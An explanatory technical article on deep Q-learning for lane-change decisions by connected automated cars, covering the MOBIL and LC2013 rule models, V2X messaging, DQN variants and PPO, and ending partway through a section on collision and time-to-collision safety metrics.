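# Deep Q-learning for lane changes by connected automated cars: safety trade-offs and failure modes

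## Lane changes, vehicle messages and mixed traffic

Deep Q-learning is a machine learning method that trains a neural network, by trial and error, to estimate how well each available action will turn out. Engineers have used it to decide whether an automated car should stay in its lane, move left or move right. The car making this decision is called the ego vehicle. If it also exchanges radio messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment, it is a connected automated vehicle (CAV). Most of the cars around it still have human drivers, so it drives in mixed traffic, which includes both automated and human-driven vehicles.

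### A decision about gaps

A lane change involves up to four other vehicles, one ahead and one behind in both the present lane and the target lane. The free distance to each is called a gap. The two gaps in the target lane determine whether the ego vehicle fits. The ego vehicle often changes lanes because a slow vehicle ahead is holding it up.

The safety of a lane change depends on the relative speed of the car behind in the target lane as well as its distance. A car 30 m back stays 30 m back if it is travelling at the same speed, but closes the gap in three seconds if it is 10 m/s faster and neither vehicle reacts. For this reason, Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, reject models based only on gaps and the ego vehicle's speed, and insist that the decision include speed differences.

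Traffic researchers classify lane changes as discretionary or mandatory. A driver makes a discretionary change to go faster or more comfortably, and a mandatory one because the lane ends, an obstacle blocks it, or the route requires an exit, a merge or a turn. Both kinds can force the following vehicle in the target lane to slow down. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mandatory lane-changing decision and control method based on game theory* that mandatory changes usually do more harm to traffic flow and safety, because they are frequent and leave the driver little choice. A car that never makes discretionary changes only loses some time, but without mandatory changes it misses its exit or stops at the end of the ramp.

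### MOBIL

Engineers had rules for this decision long before they had neural networks, and two of those rules serve as yardsticks for the learned methods. The first is MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". It judges a lane change by the accelerations that would follow from it, so it needs a second model to supply those accelerations. Its inventors use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in which a driver at speed $v$, with a gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and a closing speed $\Delta v$, accelerates at

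$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable rate of braking, $T$ the preferred time gap and $s_0$ the gap kept at a standstill. The exponent $\delta$ is usually 4. The driver's desired gap is $s^*$, and braking increases steeply once the actual gap falls below it.

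MOBIL then applies two conditions. Write $c$ for the vehicle that wants to change, $n$ for its new follower in the target lane and $o$ for its old follower, and let a tilde mark the acceleration each would have after the change. The safety condition is

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}.$$

A lane change must not force the new follower to brake harder than a set limit. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, put that limit at about 4 m/s², twice the comfortable braking rate of their "normal" driver.

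With their figures for that driver, the condition requires a gap of about 51 m behind the ego vehicle if it moves over at 25 m/s in front of a follower travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The required gap falls to 26 m if both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, and to 16 m if the ego vehicle is 2 m/s faster than the follower. The 26 m gap equals a time gap of 0.9 seconds, half of the 1.8 seconds that German road authorities recommend. So a lane change can pass MOBIL's safety test and still seem rude to the driver behind.

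The incentive condition asks whether the change is worth making:

$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}.$$

The first bracket is the ego vehicle's gain in acceleration. The second is the gain or loss of the two followers, weighted by a politeness factor $p$. With $p = 0$ the driver considers only their own gain, and with $p = 1$ the followers' accelerations count as much as the driver's own. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes that bring very little benefit, and an extra bias term can represent a keep-right rule. Kesting and colleagues apply the incentive condition only to discretionary lane changes, but the safety condition to all of them, discretionary or not.

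Anyone who uses MOBIL as a comparison has to choose these numbers, which affect how well it performs. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses separate politeness factors of 1 for vehicles to the side and 0.5 for vehicles to the rear, with a threshold of 0.1 m/s². The politeness factors were chosen heuristically as those with which MOBIL performed best, which makes the comparison fair to MOBIL.

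If the car-following model never produces a crash, lane changes under MOBIL never produce one either, which affects every simulated crash count. But Kesting and colleagues warn that models of this type assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions. The collisions that still occur come from unstable models or simple kinematics, and in their view have no predictive power. According to Treiber and Kesting, the IDM's drivers also overreact when another car cuts in and leaves a very small gap.

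### LC2013

The second benchmark is LC2013, the default lane-change model in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that many researchers use to train and test learned policies. Erdmann describes the design in *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO*, but calls it JE2013. SUMO's *Changes from Version 0.18.0 to Version 0.19.0* lists JE2013 and LC2013 as separate options, with LC2013 as the new default. Both belong to the same line of work, and Erdmann's 2014 slides on LC2013 give the same four reasons for changing lanes.

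LC2013 starts from route planning, which MOBIL deliberately leaves out, and distinguishes four kinds of lane change. A vehicle must make a strategic change to stay on its route, so this kind is mandatory in the sense above. A cooperative change helps another vehicle that is trying to enter its lane. A tactical change avoids a slow vehicle ahead, and a regulatory change clears the overtaking lane as traffic law requires.

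A strategic change becomes urgent when

$$d - o < v_{\text{look}} \times |k| \times f,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the point at which the present lane stops being usable, $o$ a deduction for vehicles already occupying the road, $v_{\text{look}}$ the speed the vehicle expects to have on the way there, and $k$ the number of lanes it must cross. The factor $f$ stands for the time a change typically takes, and Erdmann sets it to 10 for a move left and 20 for a move right. On an empty road at 30 m/s, a vehicle that has to move one lane to the right therefore treats the matter as urgent from 600 m out.

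The model uses a running score to decide on tactical lane changes. If the left lane is faster, the model adds the relative speed advantage to the score at every time step, and the vehicle tries to move left once the score passes 0.2. The threshold for a move right is ten times as large, and the right lane must be at least 5 km/h faster. If the neighbouring lane offers 30 m/s and the present one 25 m/s, the score passes the threshold after two steps for a move left and after about a dozen for a move right. If the neighbouring lane is slower, the model halves the score. The asymmetry keeps vehicles from swinging back and forth between lanes.

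When motives conflict, the model follows a fixed order of priority. Urgent strategic changes come first, followed by ruling out any change that would create a new urgent situation, making room for another vehicle with an urgent need, gaining speed, and finally making strategic changes that can still wait.

LC2013 may also slow down a vehicle that blocks another's strategic lane change, or keep it from speeding up, which Erdmann justifies as the normal reaction to a turn signal. A vehicle moving left, as in a merge from a ramp, makes a blocking follower slow down only if its own speed is above 27 m/s, because otherwise the motorway traffic would break down. If a vehicle still gets stuck, the simulator moves it elsewhere. In a simulated day of traffic in and around Braunschweig, with 650,000 vehicle movements, LC2013 cut such removals for failed strategic changes from 845 to 7.

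This is good evidence that the model avoids absurd jams, but weaker evidence that it reproduces human driving, since Erdmann tuned much of it by inspection and left calibration against measured lane use as the next task. The model's behavior also depends on its settings. According to SUMO's current manual, *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, one parameter divides the gap a driver requires in the target lane, so raising it from the default of 1 to 2 makes simulated drivers accept half the space.

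### What the radio carries

Either rule, and any learned policy that replaces it, needs the positions and speeds of the neighbouring vehicles. An automated car measures them with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A connected car can also receive them by radio. V2V means direct messages between vehicles, and V2X means messages between a vehicle and anything else, including roadside units.

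In the basic V2V message, a vehicle reports on itself. *Novel Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robust Decision Making of CAV* (Kherroubi, 2024) lists the core content as current position, speed and heading. It is called the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) in Europe and the Basic Safety Message (BSM) in the United States. A European car sends one to ten CAMs a second, with more when its movement changes quickly. An American car normally sends ten BSMs a second.

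A collective perception message reports other road users, as the sender's own sensors detect them. This is what makes it useful in mixed traffic. A 15-year-old car without a radio will never send a CAM, but a connected car driving behind it can report where it is. Kherroubi gives the conditions under which a sender transmits:

| Trigger | Value |
|---|---|
| New object | detected since the last message |
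| Time elapsed | 0.1 to 1 second |
| Change in the object's position | more than 4 m |
| Change in the object's speed | more than 0.5 m/s |
| Change in the object's heading | more than 4 degrees |

Under the specification from ETSI (2023), the European telecommunications standards body, the sender checks its list of detected objects at regular intervals and applies thresholds for position, speed and direction to each object separately. An object that crosses none of them still goes into a message once the maximum interval has passed. If no object qualifies, the sender may transmit nothing. These thresholds cover cars, trucks and motorcycles, while pedestrians, cyclists and animals fall under a separate rule and tend to be reported all together.

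Senders report fast vehicles frequently. A car at 30 m/s covers 4 m in 0.13 seconds, so a sender that checks every 0.1 seconds will report it at every second check, or five times a second. The sender will report a car moving at a steady 2 m/s with a constant heading only about once a second.

Several connected cars may detect the same truck and report it, which fills the radio channel with duplicates. Lyu, Noor-A-Rahim and colleagues (2025) compare the remedies that ETSI proposed in 2019 with the approach in the 2023 specification, which ranks objects by the value of the information. When a sender that manages several radio channels runs short of capacity, it drops the lowest-value objects first. A car may therefore be missing from a message even though the sender detected it.

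Messages help with lane changes mainly by revealing vehicles hidden behind obstacles. On-board sensors have a limited range and generally need a clear line of sight, so a truck in the next lane can hide a fast car coming up behind it. A CAM from that car, or a collective perception message from a third vehicle, reveals it before the ego vehicle pulls out. Collective perception messages can also describe the area that the sender's sensors cover, which helps the ego vehicle distinguish an empty gap from an unobserved one in a way that a list of objects alone cannot.

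Both message types describe a vehicle's position and motion but not its driver's intention, so a driver about to accelerate and close the gap looks the same in the data as one about to let the ego vehicle in. A turn signal, if the message includes its status, is at most a hint. Unlike on-board sensor data, messages can also arrive late or get lost.

### How common the equipment is

Few cars have a V2X radio. The best recent figure comes from China, where most of the effort goes into C-V2X, the cellular form of V2X. Its direct mode lets vehicles communicate without a base station. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), an article in the *National Business Daily*, reports that manufacturers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026. These made up 4.03% of new cars, and their number was up 13.6% from a year earlier.

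The share among all cars on the road must be lower, since older cars rarely have the equipment. But even if 4.03% of all vehicles had it and were scattered at random, an ego vehicle with four neighbours would have at least one connected neighbour only about 15% of the time. These figures concern the penetration rate of connectivity, which is separate from that of automation. Experiments are needed to determine how a learned policy responds to either rate.

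Governments have begun to consider making C-V2X equipment compulsory. In July 2026 China's transport ministry published a draft national standard for commercial vehicles. According to 范, all new commercial coaches, trucks and tractor units would need a factory-fitted C-V2X terminal from 25 months after the standard took effect. The evidence for a wider Chinese mandate is much weaker. It comes from one unnamed person in the industry, who told the newspaper that a working group had formed and that dozens of organisations had joined it.

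India's draft plan, which the ministry put out for comment, goes further. Telangana Today (2026) and NDTV's *How New Vehicles Will Get Crash Warnings With V2V Technology From 2028* report the same two stages. From 1 October 2027, any newly built vehicle that has V2V must meet an Indian standard called AIS-230. From 1 October 2028, every new car, bus, truck, two-wheeler and three-wheeler must have V2V. 5GAA (2026), an industry association that promotes C-V2X, pointed out in its response of 26 August that the draft depends on a standard that was not yet final, and asked for staggered dates by vehicle type.

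The United States and Europe are further from making radios compulsory. 范 says that the United States has a national deployment plan and that Europe, which once supported only DSRC, an older radio technology derived from Wi-Fi, is now neutral between DSRC and C-V2X. Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have chosen to move to C-V2X. Neither the American plan nor these companies' choice requires any manufacturer to fit a radio.

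## How a deep Q-network chooses a lane change

MOBIL and LC2013 contain explicit formulas for when to change lanes. In deep Q-learning, the designer specifies only what the car observes, what it may do and how each outcome is scored. A training algorithm then works out when to change lanes by trying many lane changes, almost always in a simulator.

### States, actions and rewards

Deep Q-learning models lane changing as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At every step the agent, the program that learns to drive the ego vehicle, reads the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state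 and action, not on earlier ones.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) describes a car that has to move from a lane of mixed traffic into a neighbouring lane reserved for platoons, which are closely spaced groups of automated cars. The state consists of 15 numbers: seven speeds, six distances and two lane indices. Every 0.5 seconds, the car chooses one of six actions: it can change lanes at its current speed, or stay in its lane with one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s².

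Other agents choose from fewer actions and decide less often. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the lane-changing agent picks left, keep or right every two seconds. The interval affects safety. If a follower in the target lane is closing at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 20 m between decisions, compared with 5 m at the half-second interval that Yin and colleagues use.

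The variables a designer leaves out of the state matter at least as much as those included. *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks* (Ran, Liang and Liu, 2025) lists 14 state variables, including the distance, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead in each of three lanes, but none for an individual vehicle behind. The network also receives each lane's density and average speed, but it cannot reliably distinguish a clear lane from one where a fast car is approaching from behind, which is the car that MOBIL's safety condition concerns.

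The list has a fixed length, so the designer must also decide what to enter for a position with no vehicle. Yin and colleagues enter the speed limit and the 200 m communication range, which makes an empty road ahead look like a car 200 m away doing 100 km/h. *Coordinated Decision Control of Lane-Change and Car-Following for Intelligent Vehicle* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2024) uses a flag that is 1 if the vehicle exists and 0 if it does not, and sets the distance to infinity when the flag is 0. Under either scheme, a car that neither sensors nor radio have detected produces the same input as an empty lane. Yin and colleagues assume that the information arrives in time, which is optimistic when few cars have radios.

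The reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step. Fang and colleagues give up to 1 for speed, −1 for each lane change and −100 for a collision. The agent learns to maximise the return, the discounted sum of these numbers:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

How far ahead the agent looks depends on both the discount factor $\gamma$ and the decision interval. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten decisions away has 35% of the weight of an immediate one. Ten decisions take five seconds if the agent chooses every half second, but 20 seconds if it chooses every two seconds. A discount factor copied from a study with a longer decision interval can therefore make an agent much more short-sighted than its designer intended.

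No car observes the full state, which includes hidden vehicles and other drivers' intentions. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the true state. Two situations that call for different actions can then look identical to the agent. Adding history or forecasts to the input is a partial remedy. Zhang, Pu and colleagues feed five seconds of the other vehicles' past motion to a prediction network, which forecasts the next four seconds for the lane-changing agent. Fang and colleagues generate two-second forecasts for the leading vehicles. Forecasts help when drivers behave like those in the training data, but they cannot reveal an undetected vehicle.

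### The learning target

The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. Suppose the agent takes $a$, collects $r$ and arrives in $s'$. From there it can expect at most the highest Q-value available in $s'$, and since that return starts one step later, it counts for $\gamma$ times as much. This gives the Bellman equation:

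$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a\right].$$

Nobody knows $Q^*$ in advance. Q-learning therefore replaces the expectation with one observed step, and the unknown Q-values on the right with the current estimates. The result is the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The algorithm then moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $y$. The target is partly an estimate too, but it includes one observed reward, and over many updates these rewards influence the estimates for earlier states.

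In the original form of Q-learning, the estimates sit in a table with one row per state. That is hopeless here: 15 state variables with ten levels each would need $10^{15}$ rows. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), and trained it on video games. The network takes the state as input and has one output per action, so a single pass gives the Q-values of left, keep and right together. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared loss

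$$L(\theta) = \big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2,$$

treating $y$ as a fixed number. The network can then estimate values for traffic it has never met exactly, by generalising from similar states. Nothing guarantees that these estimates are right.

A collision ends the episode, meaning one simulated drive. There is no next state, so the target is only the immediate reward, $y = r$, which is −100 with Fang and colleagues' numbers. If the simulation continued after the collision, the target would also include the estimated rewards of driving on.

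The target uses the maximum value over the next actions, so a crash that the agent can still avoid does not lower the value of reaching the state before it. For example, if keeping its lane would cause a crash but moving left would not, the target uses only the value of moving left. Q-learning therefore does not by itself keep a car away from states with a single escape route, and the designer has to add a penalty for small gaps to the reward.

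### Replay, target networks and exploration

Training on each step as it happens works badly, because successive moments on a motorway are nearly identical. DQN instead stores each step as a tuple $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches drawn from it. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for this: each experience can be used in many updates, random draws break up the correlation between neighbouring steps, and the buffer averages over many past versions of the agent's behaviour. Without this averaging, an agent that came to prefer moving left would soon be training mostly on experience from the left-hand side, and could get stuck there.

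Training can also become unstable because the target changes whenever the network does. Deep Q-learning addresses this with a target network, a copy of the network in training (the online network) whose weights $\theta^-$ stay frozen between periodic updates. The lane-change agent in *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ronecker and Zhu, 2023) updates this copy every 20,000 steps and keeps up to 100,000 steps in its replay buffer. The agent makes five decisions a second, so a full buffer covers about five and a half hours of driving.

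The agent also has to try actions that look bad, or it would never discover that some of them are good. Under the usual $\epsilon$-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Ronecker and Zhu lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over 150,000 steps, so their agent began by driving entirely at random. Random driving is the main reason training takes place in simulators. The algorithm can learn the value of careful driving from experience that includes random swerves, because it always calculates the target as if the agent will take the best next action.

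### One update in numbers

Suppose the ego vehicle has just kept its lane and received a reward of 0.8, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the next state, the two networks give these values:

| Next action | Online network | Target network |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Keep lane | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Move right | 2.5 | 2.5 |

DQN takes the highest value in the target network's column:

$$y_{\text{DQN}} = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 3.4 = 3.86.$$

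Double DQN (DDQN), which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, splits the job. The online network picks the action, here keeping the lane, and the target network supplies the value of that action:

$$y_{\text{DDQN}} = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 2.6 = 3.14.$$

If the online network values the action just taken at 3.0, the error is 0.86 under DQN and 0.14 under double DQN. DQN makes the larger correction because it uses the target network's high estimate of 3.4 for moving left, even though the online network no longer ranks that action first. That estimate may still be right, but under double DQN a high value enters the target only if the online network ranks the action first and the target network also values it highly.

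The bias comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If three actions are equally good and each estimate contains a random error, the highest estimate will usually be too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues cite an older result that, with $m$ actions and errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the target is too high by up to $\gamma\varepsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 0.45 with three actions and 0.64 with six. Adding speed changes to the list of actions therefore tends to increase the bias. The team also found that DQN's scores fell in several Atari games when the overestimation began.

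Overestimation does not change which action the network chooses if it raises all Q-values equally. Suppose the true values are 2.5 for keeping the lane and 2.2 for moving left into a tight gap. Adding 0.5 to both preserves the ranking, but adding it only to the lane change raises that value to 2.7, and the car moves into the gap. Errors in lane changing are probably uneven, because cars spend most of their time in one lane, so the buffer holds fewer examples of moving into a gap, and fewer still of moving into a tight one. Overestimating the value of keeping the lane loses the car some time, whereas overestimating the value of moving into a gap may make it hit the following car or force that car to brake hard. During training, a crash eventually lowers the estimate, but this correction does not happen on the road if the network's weights are frozen.

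Double DQN reduces this bias but does not remove it. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), the target network is only a delayed copy of the online network, so the two tend to have similar errors. Right after each copy they are identical, and double DQN gives the same target as DQN. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two Q-functions, each of which evaluates the actions selected by the other. Their method overestimated less than double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games. Whether the gain carries over to traffic is an open question.

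### Dueling networks and prioritised replay

Two further refinements turn up often in lane-change agents. A dueling network, introduced by Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates separately how good the situation is, $V(s)$, and how much each action adds to or takes from it, $A(s,a)$. With $m$ actions it combines them as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a').$$

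If $V$ is 10 and the three advantages are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the mean advantage is 0.2 and the Q-values are 10.3, 10.0 and 9.7. Subtracting the mean is necessary because otherwise the network could add any constant to $V$ and subtract it from every advantage without changing the Q-values.

The idea suits driving, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with Enduro, a racing game in which the choice between left and right matters only when a collision is near, while the value of the situation always matters. It may help less with lane changes, where an agent typically has only three to six actions. In their controlled test in a simple maze, dueling and ordinary networks learned at about the same speed with five actions, and the dueling network learned faster with ten and twenty.

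Prioritised replay changes which experiences the algorithm studies. Ordinary replay draws all stored steps with equal probability, so a rare near-collision has to compete with hours of uneventful cruising. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw step $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p_i$ is the size of the last error $|y - Q(s,a)|$ plus a small constant. With their exponent of 0.6, a step with the error of 0.86 from the worked example would come up about three times as often as one with an error of 0.14. Since this distorts the mix of experience, the method gives smaller weight to updates from steps it draws more often. It beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games, and Ran and colleagues use it for highway lane changes. A large error can also come from plain randomness, as Schaul and colleagues acknowledge.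 In mixed traffic, some of the steps drawn most often will be ones in which another driver did something unpredictable, from which the agent has little to learn.

### From the chosen lane to the steering wheel

A Q-network for lane changes usually outputs a proposed lane, not steering commands. A planner then computes a path to that lane, and a controller makes the car follow it. Many designs also put a safety check between the network and the planner.

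In Ronecker and Zhu's system, each action stood for a lane and a distance factor $d$. Together these set a target point in the centre of that lane, at a distance ahead of the ego vehicle equal to $d$ times its speed. At 30 m/s, $d = 3$ put the point 90 m ahead. The planner then fitted a smooth curve with as little bending as possible and no sideways speed or acceleration at either end. A separate formula controlled the speed, using the distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. The network could select a new action five times a second, so it could break off a lane change partway through.

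The distance factor let the network set how sharply the car changed lanes. On a fifth-degree polynomial, the usual curve for lane changes, moving 3.75 m sideways in four seconds causes a peak lateral acceleration of about 1.4 m/s². Doing it in two seconds raises the peak to about 5.4 m/s², enough to throw passengers against the doors.

Ronecker and Zhu's simulated car followed its curve without error, so their results concern the decision and not the steering. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Decision and Control for Automated Lane Change Behavior*, included the last step. A DQN decided whether to change lanes now or wait, a second Q-function set the acceleration, and a method called pure pursuit turned the path into steering. It aims at a point on the path at a look-ahead distance $l_d$ and sets the front wheels to the angle

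$$\delta = \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{2L\sin\alpha}{l_d}\right),$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles and $\alpha$ the angle between the car's heading and the point. For a car with $L = 2.8$ m, a point 20 m ahead and 3 degrees to the left calls for less than one degree of steering. A longer look-ahead distance gives smoother steering, and a shorter one follows the path more closely.

Newer designs keep the layers but run them at different rates. In Fang and colleagues' system, a dueling double DQN chooses the lane every two seconds, while a second learned controller sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car can therefore brake within a tenth of a second when the vehicle ahead slows down, without waiting for the next lane decision.

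### Three descriptions of the same traffic

Ronecker and Zhu also tested how the description of the traffic affects learning. One agent received a list of all other vehicles with their relative positions and speeds, a second received the same list limited to vehicles within 150 m, and a third received a grid map centred on the ego vehicle, with one layer for positions and another for speeds. Each agent had to overtake two slower cars and return to its lane, first without and then with oncoming traffic. The table gives the result of the best policy over 100 test episodes, with the average over three training runs in brackets.

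| Input | Overtaking: completed | Oncoming traffic: completed | Oncoming traffic: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 100% (74%) | 100% (67%) | 0% (0%) |
| Vehicles within 150 m | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 0% (1.6%) |
| Grid map | 100% (61%) | 75% (65%) | 0% (9.3%) |

The agent with the shorter view, 150 m, learned most reliably, and Ronecker and Zhu conclude that considering only the nearest vehicles can improve results. That is plausible for simple overtaking. The ego vehicle started at 120 km/h and the others were limited to 84 km/h, so a car ahead at that speed was 15 seconds away when it came into view. If oncoming cars also drove at 84 km/h, the same gap would close in under three seconds, which may explain why this agent had some collisions and the one with the full list had none.

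Ronecker and Zhu describe the grid agent as the more conservative one. Its best policy had no collisions, but its average over the three runs was 9.3%, the highest of the three agents, so the description fits the selected policy better than the method. For the list of all vehicles, the bracketed average of 67% is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, a possibility that the best policy's result alone would not reveal. The experiment shows that the choice of input can decide whether training succeeds, but with three runs and two other cars, it is too small to establish which input is best.

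### Policy gradients, and whether DQN is still in use

The main alternative to Q-learning is to train the policy directly. In a policy-gradient method, the network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The most common such method in this field is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It maximises

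$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better the action was than average. The symbol $\epsilon$ here is a limit on change, often 0.2, and has nothing to do with random exploration. If the old policy moved left with probability 0.10 and this went well, the objective offers no further gain once the probability reaches 0.12. The limit prevents a few lucky lane changes from transforming the policy in one round.

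DQN can reuse old experience from its buffer, so it needs less data than PPO, which collects fresh experience with the current policy for each round, though simulated data is easy to generate. PPO can also handle continuous actions such as a steering angle, while DQN needs a short list of actions whose values it can compare. Either method works for choosing between left, keep and right. Gao, Qu and Chen (2025), in *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making*, use PPO for this choice, with a planner and a conventional controller below the PPO policy.

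Yin and colleagues found that PPO did better than DQN and double DQN. It joined the platoon in about 98% of attempts with a collision rate below 1%, but needed more decision steps. Yin and colleagues attribute the result largely to the reward function's penalties for risky behavior.

Researchers still use DQN in 2026, though often in modified form. Fang and colleagues use a dueling double DQN, while *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (Zhang, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a parametrised DQN that combines a discrete lane choice with a continuous acceleration for connected automated cars. Plain DQN appears mainly as a baseline, as in Yin and colleagues' comparison.

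## How collisions, unsafe gaps and excessive caution are measured

Comparisons like the one between PPO and DQN depend on how researchers count failures. A policy can fail by moving into gaps that are too small or by refusing safe ones. Researchers have to measure both, because a car that never changes lanes does well on most safety metrics.

### Collision rates

A collision rate divides the number of collisions $N_c$ by some amount of driving, which may be the number of episodes, the number of lane changes or the distance $D$ in kilometres:

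$$R_{\text{episode}} = \frac{N_c}{N_{\text{episodes}}}, \qquad R_{\text{change}} = \frac{N_c}{N_{\text{changes}}}, \qquad R_{\text{km}} = \frac{N_c}{D}.$$

Measuring crashes per episode, per kilometre or per lane change can change which policy ranks as safer. Suppose two policies each drive 100 episodes of 2 km and crash only while changing lanes. Policy A changes lanes 400 times and crashes four times, while policy B changes lanes 50 times and crashes once. B crashes a quarter as often as A per episode and per kilometre, but it crashes in 2% of its lane changes, compared with 1% for A. B has fewer crashes because it rarely changes lanes, even though it is worse at choosing gaps.

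None of these rates accounts for how hard the cars hit each other or who caused the crash. Two studies may also count different events as collisions, even if they use the same simulator. According to the *Safety* page of the SUMO simulator's manual, SUMO by default registers a collision whenever the gap between two vehicles falls below the follower's minimum gap, normally 2.5 m. Users have to change a setting to count only physical contact.

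### Gap, headway and time to collision

Collisions are rare, so researchers also use surrogate safety measures, quantities that stand in for crashes. The simplest is the gap $s$ itself. Dividing it by the follower's speed $v_f$ gives the time gap, and adding the length $L$ of the vehicle in front gives the time headway:

$$t_{\text{gap}} = \frac{s}{v_f}, \qquad h = \frac{s + L}{v_f}.$$

If the follower is travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 26 m to a 5 m long car in front, the time gap is 0.87 seconds and the headway is 1.03 seconds. Neither measure accounts for the speed of the vehicle in front, so each has the same value whether the follower is closing fast or falling behind.

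Time to collision (TTC) includes the difference in speed. For any pair of vehicles in the same lane,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{s}{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}} \qquad \text{if } v_{\text{rear}} > v_{\text{front}}.$$

If a car is 20 m behind the ego vehicle in the target lane and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds. A car 2 m behind at the same speed as the ego vehicle has no finite TTC, although the gap is unsafe. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and the driver behind takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 0.5 m and the closing speed reaches 3 m/s before the follower starts braking. The follower would then have to brake at 12 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Any study that reports TTC should therefore also report the gap or headway.

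A lane change requires a TTC for each of the four neighbours. With $v$ for the ego vehicle's speed and $v_i$ for the neighbour's, they cover different dangers:

| Neighbour | Closing speed | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, present lane | $v - v_i$ | The ego vehicle runs into it while pulling out |
| Behind, present lane | $v_i - v$ | The ego vehicle slows to fit a gap, and this car hits it |
| Ahead, target lane | $v - v_i$ | The ego vehicle enters the lane too fast |
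| Behind, target lane | $v_i - v$ | The ego vehicle cuts in |

Before the lane change, the two target-lane values are hypothetical because they assume the ego vehicle has already moved over. The formula also assumes constant speeds and does not account for sideways contact. Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, report TTC only to the leader in the same lane. This measure could not have revealed the collisions of their rule-based baselines, which came from lateral conflicts during lane changes and merges.

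Researchers must also reduce thousands of TTC values to one number. The minimum keeps only the worst moment. Time-exposed TTC adds up the time spent below a threshold, and time-integrated TTC also counts how far below it the value fell. A traditional threshold is 1.5 seconds, but the SUMO simulator's *SSM Device*, which logs surrogate measures, defaults to 3 seconds, so a count of "conflicts" means little without its threshold.

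### Braking and post-encroachment time

A TTC of 4 seconds can describe an easy situation or a fairly demanding one. The required deceleration, often called DRAC (deceleration rate to avoid a crash), separates them:

$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{(v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}})^2}{2s} = \frac{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}}{2\,\text{TTC}}.$$

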